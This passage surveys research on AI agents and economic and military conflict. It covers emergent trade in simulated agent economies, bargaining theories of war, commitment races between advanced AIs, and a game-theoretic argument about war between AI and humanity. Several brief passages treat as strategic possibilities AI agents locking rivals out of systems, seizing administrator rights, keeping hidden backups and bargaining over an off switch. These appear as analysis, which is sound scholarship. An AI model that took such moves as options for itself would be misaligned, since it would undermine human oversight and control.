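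Opening the borders raised total reward but left some agents worse off. A Banana Farmer in the apple-rich region did best behind thick walls, where bananas were scarce and it had few competitors. Agents in the middle region did best with thin walls, since only they could trade with both sides.

About half the agents in the middle region became merchants when the walls were thin and the region had only a quarter of its usual trees. They bought fruit where it was cheap, carried it across and sold it where it was expensive. Merchants earned more than farmers of the same type in the region who sold only their own harvest, by 22% for Apple Farmers and 32% for Banana Farmers. No merchants appeared when the region kept half or more of its trees. Apparently the agents resold fruit only when their own trees didn't supply enough to sell.

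### When trained agents failed to trade

Trade depended on details that an economist might leave out of a model. In the standard version, an agent that hasn't eaten for 30 steps loses a point of reward per step. Trained agents almost never incur this penalty, but when the researchers removed it, trade didn't develop. Without the penalty, agents had no reason to keep fruit in reserve, so they ate it at once and had nothing left to offer when they happened to try a trading action. Apple Farmers also spent much of their time slowly harvesting bananas for themselves. When the researchers made that impossible, trade did develop without the penalty, though later.

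The automatic swap mattered just as much. In another version, agents could drop fruit on the ground or hand it to a neighbour. Two agents could have traded by giving in turn, but the first would have had to trust the second to reciprocate. The agents tried these actions a few times early in training and then abandoned them. In human societies, property law and custom protect whoever gives first from being exploited, and Johanson and colleagues acknowledge that they built a substitute for those institutions into the program.

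Quadrupling the penalty for each step an agent took also suppressed trade almost entirely. Adding a market stall that stayed in one place and always made the same offers restored it, because agents no longer had to find a partner who was learning at the same time. With an older learning algorithm, half the agents never learned even to feed themselves, and trade didn't develop.

In one variation, Johanson and colleagues added an action for accepting the best nearby offer. In all 14 conditions they tried, one group of farmers made all the offers, the other only accepted, and the price moved in favour of the group making offers. The agent that proposes also has an advantage in Rubinstein's bargaining model, but for a different reason. Here, accepting was easier to learn than choosing among 18 possible offers, so the agents that learned it soon stopped trying anything else, and the others could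 offer them worse terms without losing their trade.

### A town run by language models

Language models learn what shops, wages and prices are from human writing, so they don't need hundreds of thousands of episodes to learn to trade. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) puts 100 language-model agents in a simulation of Lakeside, a district of Pokhara in Nepal. The town has 762 places of business and 3,981 priced menu items. Agents can walk around, buy food, work shifts, pay each other, talk and keep notes. Some own businesses and can set prices and wages. The program tracks every rupee, so money can enter or leave the town only through recorded accounts for tourists and the government.

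In the main experiment, the researchers compared two-week runs with different tourist arrival rates, the highest twelve times the lowest. All of these runs, like most of the others, used Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model.

| Average per two-week run | 0.5 tourists per hour | 6 tourists per hour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tourist spending (rupees) | 87,639 | 1,133,633 | 12.9 |
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
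| Businesses with any sales | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per active business (rupees) | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Wages paid to agents (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Menu items repriced | 0.27% | 0.32% | 1.2 |

More businesses made sales, and each of them earned about three times as much. Wages and menu prices barely changed, and the small differences could be due to chance. As a share of revenue, wages fell from 90% to 20%. Revenue excluding tourist spending was about 200,000 rupees at both settings, which suggests residents bought no more in a booming town than in a quiet one.

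### Why good transactions did not make an adjusting economy

The agents were competent at single transactions, and about 96% of their economic actions succeeded. But an economy adjusts only if someone changes a price, a wage or a spending plan in response to new conditions, and the agents almost never did. In a typical run, only about 18 of their roughly 28,000 actions set a price. Owners earned far more when tourists came even if they changed nothing, so they were under no pressure to reconsider.

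The other kinds of economy had that push built in. In Sugarscape, each pair of agents sets a new price for every trade. In Fruit Market, the program served the most generous offer first, so an agent could win customers by offering slightly more, and training reinforced whatever had earned more reward. When Johanson and colleagues required offers to match exactly and removed the priority for generous ones, trade usually survived but prices no longer followed scarcity reliably. A language model in the town isn't retrained on its profits, so it would have to identify an opportunity and act on it.

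Money that went directly to residents didn't circulate either. In a separate set of runs, Regmi and colleagues gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents. Almost two weeks later, these agents still held 96.7% of the extra money. By two measures, they spent 3% and 4% of the windfall, compared with 20% to 50% for human households. Shops therefore gained almost nothing from it, and the money never reached the next worker or supplier.

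Some of this rigidity comes from the simulation's design, which made menu prices sticky from the start. Regmi and colleagues didn't separate this effect from the owners' passivity, and they didn't test whether reminding owners that they could raise wages would help. A constant price is a failure to adjust only if the businesses were short of stock, staff or seats, and the reported results don't show that they were. The flat wages and unspent windfalls are better evidence that the agents weren't responding.

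The agents could also have adjusted by talking to each other, but 97% of invitations to talk failed, mostly because the platform limited the number of simultaneous conversations. Workers therefore had little chance to bargain over pay. The agents kept sending invitations even though each failure came with a readable explanation, another example of their repeating a routine without learning from its results.

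### Wealth over longer runs

After two simulated weeks, the wealth ranking of the town's agents had barely changed. The correlation between their initial and final ranks was 0.964, where 1 means that no agent changed rank. Only 21% of agents had moved to a different fifth of the distribution, compared with the 80% expected if ranks were reshuffled at random.

In longer runs, the correlation fell to 0.832 after 12 weeks and 0.752 after 26, and the share of agents that had changed fifths rose to 45% and then 46%. Inequality also declined slightly. The 12-week figures come from four runs and the 26-week figures from only one, but every 12-week run showed more movement than every two-week run. Money was moving all along, but too slowly for a two-week experiment to detect. Most simulations of language-model societies last no longer than two weeks, so the stable inequality they report may be due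 mainly to their short length.

The results also depended on the model. When Regmi and colleagues replaced Qwen with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in otherwise matched runs, median wealth fell by 23%, movement between fifths of the distribution rose by 62%, and economic actions failed about twice as often. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on wealth or inequality, but the test used only six matched pairs of runs and could have missed a moderate effect. The researchers didn't vary the tourist rate in the same way with gpt-oss-20b, so the flat wages may be partly specific to Qwen. Stronger models might manage a business more actively.

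### Exchange where nobody can steal

Exchange depends on several of the same conditions in all three generations of agents. Agents need to differ in what they have or want, as Sugarscape's agents do when their rates of substitution differ and Fruit Market's do by design. They need to keep a surplus long enough to offer it, and they need to meet or at least know where to find a buyer. Most importantly, each agent needs to be sure of receiving something in return for what it gives up.

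In all three cases the program supplied that last condition. Sugarscape's trade rule moves both goods together, Fruit Market swaps them in one step, and the town records each payment and gives agents no way to rob each other. The closest thing to a test of the condition's importance is a version of Fruit Market in which an agent could take a gift and give nothing back. Trade never started in that version. Leibo and colleagues' Gathering had the opposite limitation, because its agents could disable a rival but had nothing to trade.

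The agents in these economies traded, but trade was the only way to get what another agent held. Models of production and seizure and the language-model versions of Sugarscape let agents either trade or take, so they can show whether agents still trade when taking is possible and perhaps easier.

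## Why would rational agents fight instead of settling?

Suppose two agents share a cluster of computers, and each can cancel the other's jobs and lock the other out. They could divide the machine time or fight over all of it. A fight ruins half-finished work, so it leaves them with less in total than they had to divide. If they instead divided the machine time according to the likely result of a fight, they could also keep what the fight would have destroyed. Agents that can foresee this should settle, but states can foresee it too, and they sometimes go to war.

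Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave the standard account of this puzzle. He wrote about states, but his argument applies to any two sides that can fight over something, so "war" here means any costly attempt to take a resource by force. Fearon argued that earlier explanations didn't show why the two sides fail to find a deal that gives both of them more than war would. The lack of a world police force explains only why states can go to war, and a large expected gain explains only why war might tempt them.

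### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B go to war over a resource of size 1, and the winner takes all of it. A wins with probability p. Whoever wins, the fighting itself makes A lose a and B lose b. On average, A gets p − a from war and B gets 1 − p − b.

A peaceful deal gives A a share x and leaves 1 − x for B. A prefers the deal to war if x is more than p − a. B prefers it if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − b, or equivalently if x is less than p + b. Both sides therefore prefer any share between p − a and p + b to war. These shares form the bargaining range, and its width, a + b, is the total value the two sides would lose by fighting.

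With p = 0.6 and costs of 0.1 each, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, so both prefer any settlement that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. If these war payoffs serve as the disagreement point in Nash's bargaining solution, A gets 0.6. Making A stronger shifts the range but doesn't eliminate it. At p = 0.9 the range is 0.8 to 1, so B has to accept much worse terms but still does better than by fighting.

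The result rests on three assumptions. First, both sides must recognize that there is one true probability of A winning, even if they don't know what it is. Second, neither side can be risk-seeking, since a risk-seeking agent might prefer a 60% chance of getting the whole resource to a guaranteed 60% share. Risk-averse agents have a wider range of acceptable deals, because they will give something up to avoid the gamble. Third, the resource must be finely divisible. If these conditions hold and the agents still fight, something must have kept them from finding a deal in the acceptable range or from relying on it.

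### Private information and the motive to bluff

The two sides may disagree about who would win. If A puts its own chance at 0.8 and B puts A's chance at 0.5, A insists on at least 0.7 and B concedes at most 0.6. No settlement is acceptable to both when their estimates differ in this way by more than the total cost of war, here 0.2.

Fearon argued that this explanation is incomplete. Rational agents with the same evidence should reach the same estimate, so a disagreement must come from something only one side knows. If they shared that information, they could find a deal that both prefer to war, so a full explanation must include why they don't share it.

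One reason is that a bluff can win better terms. Suppose both sides know that p is 0.6 and that war would cost A 0.1, but only B knows what war would cost B. A thinks there is a 25% chance that B is tough, with a cost of 0.1, and a 75% chance that B is soft, with a cost of 0.3. A makes one demand, and B must accept it or fight. If B is indifferent, it accepts.

| A's demand | If B is tough (25%) | If B is soft (75%) | A's average payoff |
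|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | B accepts, A gets 0.7 | B accepts, A gets 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | B fights, A gets 0.5 | B accepts, A gets 0.9 | 0.8 |

The greedy demand gives A more on average, so a rational A makes it and accepts a one-in-four risk of war. The cautious demand is better only if B is more than 50% likely to be tough, or if A's losses from war would exceed 0.5.

A can't reliably learn how much B would lose in a war by asking, because a soft B that passed for tough would keep 0.3 instead of 0.1 and so has a reason to lie. Fearon proved a general version of this. If B's announcements don't themselves affect either side's payoff and A does not choose its demand at random, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the announcements don't change the risk of war. To be believed, B has to do something that a soft B would not find worthwhile, such as mobilizing an army, but such actions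 can cause the war they were meant to prevent.

Sometimes the motive is to hide strength rather than exaggerate it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at even. Japan knew more about both armies, but the Russians would not have believed it if it had simply said it was stronger than they thought, and revealing its plan of attack would have made the plan less likely to work. An agent that has found a flaw in a rival's software is in a similar position, because the rival can repair any flaw it learns about.

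Private information explains some wars better than others. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell pointed out that fighting reveals each side's strength, so a war that starts because the two sides don't know each other's strength should end soon after they learn it. Yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. Powell also noted that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it became more certain of Hitler's aims, whereas in the standard models of private information, better knowledge leads to a settlement.

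### Promises that will not hold

Agents may also fight when neither has private information. They may face a commitment problem, in which at least one of them can't make a promise it will still want to keep later. This can rule out a deal that both would prefer to war.

Preventive war is the clearest case. Suppose A and B divide a prize of 1 in each of two periods. The winner of a war in the first period keeps both prizes, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A's chance of winning is 0.8 now but will fall to 0.2 in the second period, and both sides know this.

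If A attacks now, it expects 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5, and B expects 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3. If A waits, B will be the stronger side in the second period and could expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from fighting over the remaining prize, so B will leave A no more than 0.3. Even if B gives up the entire first prize to prevent the attack, A gets at most 1.3 by waiting, so it attacks.

A and B would both prefer a deal in which A takes the whole first prize and 0.6 of the second. A would get 1.6 instead of 1.5, and B would get 0.4 instead of 0.3. But in the second period, B could get 0.7 by fighting instead of the agreed 0.4, so both can foresee that B would break its promise.

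In Fearon's account, A, the declining side, attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once B has grown stronger, not because it expects B to attack later. B may therefore gain by giving away some of its new strength. This is how Fearon interpreted the old diplomatic custom of "compensation," in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make matching gains.

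Powell found that bargaining breaks down, in this case and several others, if power shifts by more in one period than peace would save. In the example, B's payoff from fighting rises from 0.3 to 0.7, a shift of 0.4, while peace saves only 0.2. If A's chance of winning fell only to 0.4, B's payoff from fighting would rise to 0.5. The shift would then equal the saving, and B could offer A just enough to prevent a fight. The danger therefore depends on how fast A's power declines as well as how far.

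Concessions can shift power too. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more. Similarly, an agent that ended a dispute over the cluster by giving administrator rights to its rival would risk the rival using those rights to press for more in the next dispute.

First-strike advantages create a commitment problem even when the agents' relative power stays the same. Suppose A wins 75% of the time if it attacks first but only 45% if B does, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. A is then tempted to attack unless it gets more than 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65, and B is tempted unless A's share is below 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55. No share satisfies both. Fearon compared this to two gunslingers who would both prefer peace to a duel but can't trust each other not to shoot first. Meeting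 repeatedly doesn't help them, because whoever gets shot can't retaliate later.

Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often cause wars between states on their own. He thought it more likely that they narrow the range of settlements both sides would accept, which makes other bargaining problems harder to solve. First-strike advantages could matter more for software agents, since an agent that locks its rival out of a system may leave it unable to strike back.

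### Goods that cannot be divided

Some things can't be split, such as a throne or exclusive control of a machine. If every possible settlement gives everything to one side, there may be no settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon accepted this as a possible cause of war but thought it was rarely the real one, because the sides can usually add a payment, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

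Powell argued that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. A war over an indivisible good is already a lottery. If A wins with probability p = 0.6 and fighting lowers each side's payoff by 0.1, war gives A an average of 0.5 and B 0.3. Drawing lots with the same odds would give them 0.6 and 0.4, so both would prefer it to war. But if B loses the draw, it gets nothing by respecting the result and can still expect 0.3 from a war. Unless something binds the loser, A has no reason to rely on the lottery.

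The distinction matters for agents on a shared platform because a cluster's scheduler can draw lots for an exclusive slot and then lock out the loser. This removes the problem even though the slot remains indivisible.

### Laboratory tests

These mechanisms are hard to test on real wars, because private information is always present and historians can't know everything each side knew. *Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek, 2015) tested them on people in a laboratory. A commitment problem sharply increased the number of conflicts, but private information made no significant difference.

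That supports Powell's emphasis on commitment, but it doesn't rule out private information as a cause of fighting. Quek compared games with and without private information in a setting where power was already shifting, and the fighting caused by the shift may have hidden a smaller effect of private information. Quek's earlier thesis, *Rationalist Causes of War* (2013), also found that three ways of enforcing agreements each reduced conflict, as one would expect if broken promises were the cause.

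The closest test with language models covers less of the theory. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had agents choose each round between attacking and doing nothing. The outcomes were ranked as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with attacking as defection, and any attack ended the game. Four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini) each played 20 games of every version.

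| Version of the game | Games that ended in an attack | Average quiet rounds before an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of rounds | 65% | 0.02 |
| Three agents, unknown number of rounds | 81.3% | 0.5 |
| Two agents, ten rounds announced in advance | 100% | 1.7 |
| Two agents that can exchange messages, unknown number of rounds | 42.5% | 0.03 |

An attack ended the game, so nobody could retaliate later, and the models were in roughly the position of Fearon's gunslingers. In the two versions with two agents and an unknown number of rounds, nearly every attack came in the first round. With three agents or an announced end, early attacks were still common, but some games went longer without one. Messages reduced the fighting even though they weren't binding. This is consistent with Fearon's result about announcements that carry no penalty, which concerns claims that a side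 would like to exaggerate, such as how willing it is to fight. Chupilkin's agents mostly used their messages to announce intentions and propose rules.

The game had no resource to divide, no shift in power and no secret strengths, so it doesn't test whether language models would find a deal inside a bargaining range. The prompt also ranked the outcomes without giving them numerical values. Whether attacking in the first round was a good choice depends on how much many quiet rounds are worth compared with one successful attack, which the models couldn't calculate from the ranking.

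### Incompatible commitments, spite and unforgivingness

Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* extends Fearon's list to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. It keeps private information and commitment problems and adds miscoordination, which Fearon had set aside by assuming that agents find a peaceful equilibrium whenever one exists.

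The most worrying miscoordination occurs when both sides commit to incompatible demands. In the example with a range from 0.5 to 0.7, suppose each side can bind itself to a demand before it learns what the other has done. A can commit to demanding 0.68, and B can commit to demanding 0.48. If only one of them commits, the other accepts the rest. If neither does, they settle on 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. If both do, they fight, because their demands add up to 1.16.

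This is a game of Chicken. An agent that commits to a firm demand gains 0.08 if the other side is flexible and loses 0.02 if the other side is firm. Committing is therefore better unless the agent thinks the other is more than 80% likely to have committed too. Two agents that each put that chance at one half will both commit and end up in a war that neither wanted, even though they know each other's strength and costs and can keep their word.

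Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, described the pressure this creates to commit before the other side does. An agent in such a race binds itself when it has had the least time to think. Being better at making binding promises doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, writes in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that credible commitments could make new kinds of cooperation possible, but could also let several parties lock in demands that can't all be met.

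Clifton also considers agents for which conflict isn't really costly. A spiteful agent values harm to its rival. Suppose A and B each count every unit the other loses as half a unit gained. With p = 0.6 and costs of 0.1, the bargaining range shrinks from 0.5–0.7 to about 0.57–0.63. If they count each unit the other loses as a full unit gained, the range disappears, because their interests are then completely opposed.

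An unforgiving agent would rather punish its rival indefinitely than accept any settlement but the one it prefers. Two such agents that prefer different settlements behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, although neither chose to commit.

Clifton considers the extreme forms of both traits unlikely. Milder forms are still a concern because they narrow the range of deals both sides would accept, which leaves less room for error when agents also bluff or can't trust each other. These milder forms could arise by accident in training. If a developer keeps whichever agents score highest relative to the others, an agent can succeed by lowering its rivals' scores, even if its own score also drops somewhat.

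### Would sufficiently capable agents always settle?

One view is that very capable agents would overcome all of these obstacles. War wastes resources that both sides want, so agents that kept fighting would be failing by their own standards. If they can agree on how a war would probably end, they can divide the resources accordingly without fighting.

Clifton describes how artificial agents might overcome both bluffing and broken promises. To deal with bluffing, the agents could copy themselves and let the copies inspect each other. The copies would report back only what is needed to reach a bargain, so an agent could prove its strength without revealing a secret weapon. To deal with broken promises, the agents could use a "value handshake", jointly building a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. In the preventive-war example, the successor would control both prizes and devote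 1.6 to A's goals and 0.4 to B's. B could not break the deal because it would no longer control anything to fight with.

Two mathematical results support this view. Clifton cites a 2010 theorem by Kalai and colleagues about agents that can make their commitments depend on each other's, as in "I will cooperate if and only if you have committed to this same rule". If such agents also share a source of randomness, any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone is an equilibrium. According to later work by DiGiovanni and Clifton, an efficient equilibrium also exists for agents with private information if each can reveal it on condition that the other first commits to a particular agreement.

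These results show that a peaceful equilibrium exists, but not that the agents will reach it. They may commit to incompatible demands before any inspection, and honesty afterwards will not make those demands compatible. Agents could reduce this danger with a fallback rule, such as a second round of bargaining if their first commitments clash, but their fallback rules would also have to be compatible.

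A forum post called *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that artificial superintelligences (ASIs) could escape the race, in part because an agent can resist a rival's pressure by making its own commitment before simulating the rival. The author later reported a possibly fatal flaw and narrowed the claim, saying that if both sides race and their demands clash slightly, the proposed solution might still prevent a disaster.

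AI systems may also become able to start a destructive conflict well before they can inspect another mind or design a trustworthy successor. Until then, they might be little better than people at solving these problems. Clifton adds that an agent might fall dangerously behind its rivals while making itself transparent. Partial progress could even do harm, since an agent whose threats have become somewhat more credible may make more of them and have to carry some out.

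Inspection also has limits. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that existing schemes for conditional commitments require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical. Inspection works only if the inspected copy is the agent that will actually act. And an agent's willingness to fight may depend on so many things that others can discover it only by running simulations that require a lot of computation.

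The optimistic view is probably right about agents that can already inspect each other fully and make binding commitments before either has made a demand. It is much less convincing about the period when agents are still acquiring those abilities, which is also when they would have to decide how to use them.

### Could AI and humanity reach a settlement?

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model to a conflict between people and AI systems that have roughly equal power but different goals. He argues that the standard causes of war would be unusually strong in that case.

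Humans and AI systems would both have poor information about their chances in a war, because benchmark scores don't translate into odds of winning and there are no earlier wars between them to learn from. Goldstein acknowledged that uncertainty alone doesn't eliminate the bargaining range, since both sides could be equally uncertain and still agree on the odds. He expected the two sides to disagree because they would analyse evidence differently, and because many people might regard AI systems as tools that could never win.

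His argument about shifting power is stronger, because it closely matches the preventive-war example. Humanity is in A's position if AI systems keep gaining capabilities, and Powell's condition suggests that sudden jumps are the most dangerous. Some likely disputes, such as those over an off switch or an AI system's right to improve itself, also resemble the one over the Finnish islands, because any concession changes the two sides' strength in the next round of bargaining.

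Goldstein also asked what would keep such a war limited. He modelled this as a Stag Hunt, in which each side does better by holding back only if the other is likely enough to do the same. Focal points have often helped human enemies hold back. These are obvious stopping places that each side expects the other to recognize, such as a coastline or the line between soldiers and civilians. An AI system may have no cities or civilians to be spared in return, and its data centres may be inside human cities.

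To reduce the risk, Goldstein proposed better measurement of AI capabilities, limits on how fast they grow, and a place for AI systems in democratic institutions. He also suggested giving AI systems their own territory so that the two sides would have a border to respect. But territory and its resources could make AI systems stronger, which would add to the concern about shifting power.

Readers of an online summary by Goldstein questioned the set-up. One doubted that there would be a single human side and a single AI side. Goldstein replied that the argument requires only one AI system, or one group acting together, with enough power to compete with states. Another reader objected that an AI disaster might be more like a hurricane than a rival, with nobody to negotiate with. The bargaining model doesn't cover that case, because it assumes both sides can make and understand offers.

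The model also becomes less reassuring as the sides become less equal. If an AI system had a 99% chance of winning, and its losses from fighting would equal 1% of what was at stake, it would accept no share below 98%. A bargaining range would still exist, but humanity could keep at most 2% in any settlement.

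## Does scarcity make fighting pay?

In Fearon's account, each side's chance of winning is fixed. But an agent can usually raise its chance by spending on weapons or guards, or, if it is software, on attack tools and defences. Economists model how agents divide their resources between fighting and useful work when no court or police force protects what they make. In *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) define conflict as any interaction in which the parties choose costly inputs that work against one another. This definition covers war, lawsuits, lobbying, and arming that never leads to a battle.

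The standard model doesn't predict that agents will fight more when resources run short. The idea seems intuitive, though, and the economist Jack Hirshleifer wrote of "a choice between fighting and starving".

### How effort turns into winning

A contest success function is a formula that turns the efforts spent on fighting into chances of winning. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, call the ratio form the workhorse of the field:

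p₁ = G₁ᵐ / (G₁ᵐ + G₂ᵐ)

Here G₁ and G₂ are the two agents' fighting efforts, and p₁ is the first agent's chance of winning the whole prize. p₁ can also stand for the first agent's share if they divide the prize, since a risk-neutral agent values the two equally. The exponent m measures how decisive fighting is. An agent that puts in twice as much effort as its rival wins 59% of the time if m is 0.5, 67% if m is 1 and 80% if m is 2.

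In *Anarchy*, Skaperdas (2005) suggests that m was higher for the large armies and artillery of the Thirty Years' War than for the feudal levies of medieval Europe. When Garfinkel and Skaperdas wrote their review, they knew of no attempt to estimate such a function from data. Theorists usually keep m at or below 1 to guarantee an equilibrium in which agents don't randomize.

Under the ratio form, an agent that spends nothing loses everything to a rival that spends anything, so mutual disarmament can never be an equilibrium. In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, Hirshleifer (1989) considered this a serious flaw, since peace and surrender both happen, and proposed a formula that uses the difference between the two efforts instead. In one of his examples, both sides value the prize at 100, neither spends anything and each gets 50. In another, one side values the prize at 400 and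 the other at 100. The first spends about 66 and gets 93% of the prize, while the second surrenders, spending nothing, and still gets 7%.

Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited open battlefields with full information, and the difference form suited conflicts with refuges, poor information or a victor that tires. A hidden backup would give a software agent such a refuge. The models below use the ratio form unless noted otherwise, so they always involve some arming.

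### Producing or fighting

Suppose two agents each have resources R and divide them between fighting and production. One unit of resources makes one unit of output. Nobody's output is secure, so all of it goes into a common pot that the agents contest. The first agent's payoff is its share of the pot times the size of the pot:

p₁ × (2R − G₁ − G₂)

If the agent spends one more unit on fighting, its share rises but the pot shrinks by one unit, which costs the agent p₁. At the best choice, the gain and the cost are equal:

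(rise in p₁ from one more unit) × (2R − G₁ − G₂) = p₁

Because the agents are identical, they both choose the same effort G and each has a share of one half. From the ratio form, one more unit of effort then raises an agent's share by m/(4G). Substituting these values gives

m/(4G) × 2(R − G) = 1/2, so G = mR / (1 + m).

Each agent spends half its resources on fighting if m is 1, and a third if m is 0.5. With R = 100 and m = 1, each spends 50 on fighting, produces 50 and ends up with 50. They would have 100 each if neither fought. But if one agent alone cut its fighting effort to 40, its share would fall to 44% of a combined output of 110, leaving it with 49.

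In this model, scarcity alone does not make agents more warlike, because the share of resources they spend on fighting, m/(1 + m), does not depend on R. If both agents' resources fall from 100 to 50, each still spends half on fighting, or 25 instead of 50. With fewer resources, there is less to produce but also less to steal, and the two effects cancel out.

Grossman and Mendoza (2002), in *Scarcity and Appropriative Competition*, point out that the cancellation also occurs under common assumptions about production and the value of consumption. In some simpler models, scarcity reduces fighting. For example, suppose the agents fight over a fixed prize that neither produced. If m is 1, each spends a quarter of the prize's value on fighting, so a smaller prize leads to less fighting.

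Insecurity can also stop agents from working together. Garfinkel and Skaperdas add a second product that is worth less but that nobody can take. With m = 1, two agents that make the better product end up with 50 each after arming themselves. If the safe product is worth 60% as much per unit, each can get 60 by making only that, so they give up a joint output that would have been worth 100 to each of them under secure property. This problem did not arise in the economies where agents learned to trade, because the program made theft impossible.

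### When a shortage does raise fighting

A shortage can raise fighting by making the contested resource more valuable. Garfinkel and Skaperdas find that arming is proportional to the resource's market value in a version of the model where agents can use an outside market to sell what they seize. Suppose two agents contest a fixed block of machine time that the winner can resell. If a shortage elsewhere doubles the price, the agents spend twice as much on fighting, even though the amount of machine time hasn't changed.

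Grossman and Mendoza describe another cause, which is that an agent may need the resource to survive. In their model, many identical people compete for resources in a common pool. Each person divides their time between competing and leisure, and those who consume more are more likely to live to the next period. The fraction of time each spends competing is

(α + S × V) / γ,

up to a maximum of 1. Here α is the weight a person puts on current consumption, γ is the value of leisure and V is how much better it is to survive than to die. S measures how strongly consumption affects survival. If consuming 1% more raises the chance of survival by half a percentage point, S is 0.5.

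If consumption didn't affect survival, S would be zero, and people would spend the same fraction of their time competing however much food there was. With α = 1 and γ = 4, that fraction would be 25%. If V is 4 and S is 0.05 when food is plentiful, people spend 30% of their time competing. If S rises to 0.5 in a temporary shortage, they spend 75%.

This result depends on Grossman and Mendoza's assumption that S is larger when resources are short. The assumption is plausible for people near starvation, since a little more food makes a great difference to them and hardly any to the well fed. Sugarscape's agents also have a survival threshold, because they die when their sugar runs out. An agent that only works more slowly when it has less computing power has no such threshold, so a shortage need not raise S.

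People in a shortage compete harder if they expect a richer future, because survival is then worth more to them. Suppose V, the value of survival, rises from 4 to 6. They then spend all their time competing, but nobody gets a larger share because everyone does the same. If each has a 40% chance of surviving, the better future adds 0.8 to expected utility (0.4 × 2) and the lost leisure subtracts 1 (0.25 × 4), so everyone is worse off. Grossman and Mendoza call this the "paradox of anticipated abundance".

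It occurs only when resources are currently very scarce. A lasting shortage raises competition less than a temporary one, because survival is worth less when the future is also poor. In this model, agents therefore compete hardest when resources are very scarce now but they expect more later.

Grossman and Mendoza cite research on Easter Island as historical support. On one reading of the evidence, the island's palms ran out after its population peaked around 1400, food consumption fell, people carved fewer statues and violent competition broke out. They also cite famines in premodern China that repeatedly led to intense competition for resources. These cases fit the theory but don't test its central assumption about survival.

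### When a lawless order lasts

A system can be stable even when its agents spend a third or half of their resources on fighting. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 1995) defines anarchy as a system in which participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. Hirshleifer considered it a spontaneous order, distinct from chaos. His examples in the 2009 reprint include gangs in Prohibition-era Chicago, miners and claim jumpers in the California gold rush, and animals that defend territories.

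Hirshleifer found that such an order lasts only if fighting has strongly diminishing returns, meaning that decisiveness is low enough, and if incomes exceed the minimum that participants need to survive.

When agents fight repeatedly, the decisiveness of conflict (m) can determine whether an initial advantage shrinks or grows. Suppose two agents always put the same fraction of their resources into fighting, and the outcome of each round determines their resources in the next. One starts with twice as much as the other. If m is 0.5, its advantage shrinks from 2:1 to 1.41:1 after one round and 1.19:1 after two, so the agents approach equality. If m is 2, the advantage grows to 4:1, then 16:1, then 256:1, and the richer agent soon has almost everything.

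Scarcity matters for the second condition. In the production-or-fighting model, each agent ends up with R/(1 + m). Suppose an agent needs 60 to survive. With R = 100 and m = 0.5, each gets 67 and the order can last. If R falls to 80, each still puts a third of its resources into fighting but ends up with only 53. A shortage can therefore leave agents with too little to survive even if it doesn't make them more aggressive. Higher decisiveness can have the same effect, since each agent gets only 50 when R = 100 and m = 1.

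Hirshleifer argued that when the conditions fail, anarchy may give way to a more organized system such as a hierarchy, in which someone controls access to the resource. On a computing cluster, the controller might be one agent that has taken over the administrator's account. Garfinkel and Skaperdas add that traditional hierarchies reduce fighting among their members but tend to replace it with fighting between rulers.

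The other possibility is what Hirshleifer called "amorphy", or formlessness. Nobody holds or defends a resource, and everyone consumes it on the move, as fish do in the open sea. On the cluster, agents would take whatever machine time came free without trying to keep a machine. They would put no effort into defending territory, but they could still crowd each other out or use up the resource.

### The paradox of power

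So far the two agents in the production-or-fighting model have had equal resources. Hirshleifer (1991) argued in *The Paradox of Power* that when resources are unequal, poorer or smaller contenders often improve their relative position, because they have reason to invest relatively more in fighting.

If both agents produce something and are equally productive, each spends the same amount on fighting, equal to m/(1 + m) of the two agents' average resources. They spend the same amount because moving a unit from production to fighting shrinks the common pot by one unit whichever agent does it, and gives either agent the same increase in share. This spending takes up a larger fraction of the poorer agent's resources, but both agents get the same share of the pot, so the inequality disappears.

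This complete levelling happens only if the poorer agent can put as much into fighting as its rival does. To do so, it needs more than a fifth of the richer agent's resources if m is 0.5, and more than a third if m is 1. With less than that, it puts in everything it has and still can't match its rival. The table shows the model's results for two agents that start with 160 and 40, so the richer one has 80% of the resources.

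| Decisiveness m | Richer agent's fighting effort | Poorer agent's fighting effort | Richer agent's share of output | Final payoffs (richer, poorer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 | 33 | 50% | 67, 67 |
| 1 | 49 | 40 | 55% | 61, 49 |
| 2 | 61 | 40 | 70% | 69, 30 |
| 4 | 61 | 40 | 85% | 84, 15 |

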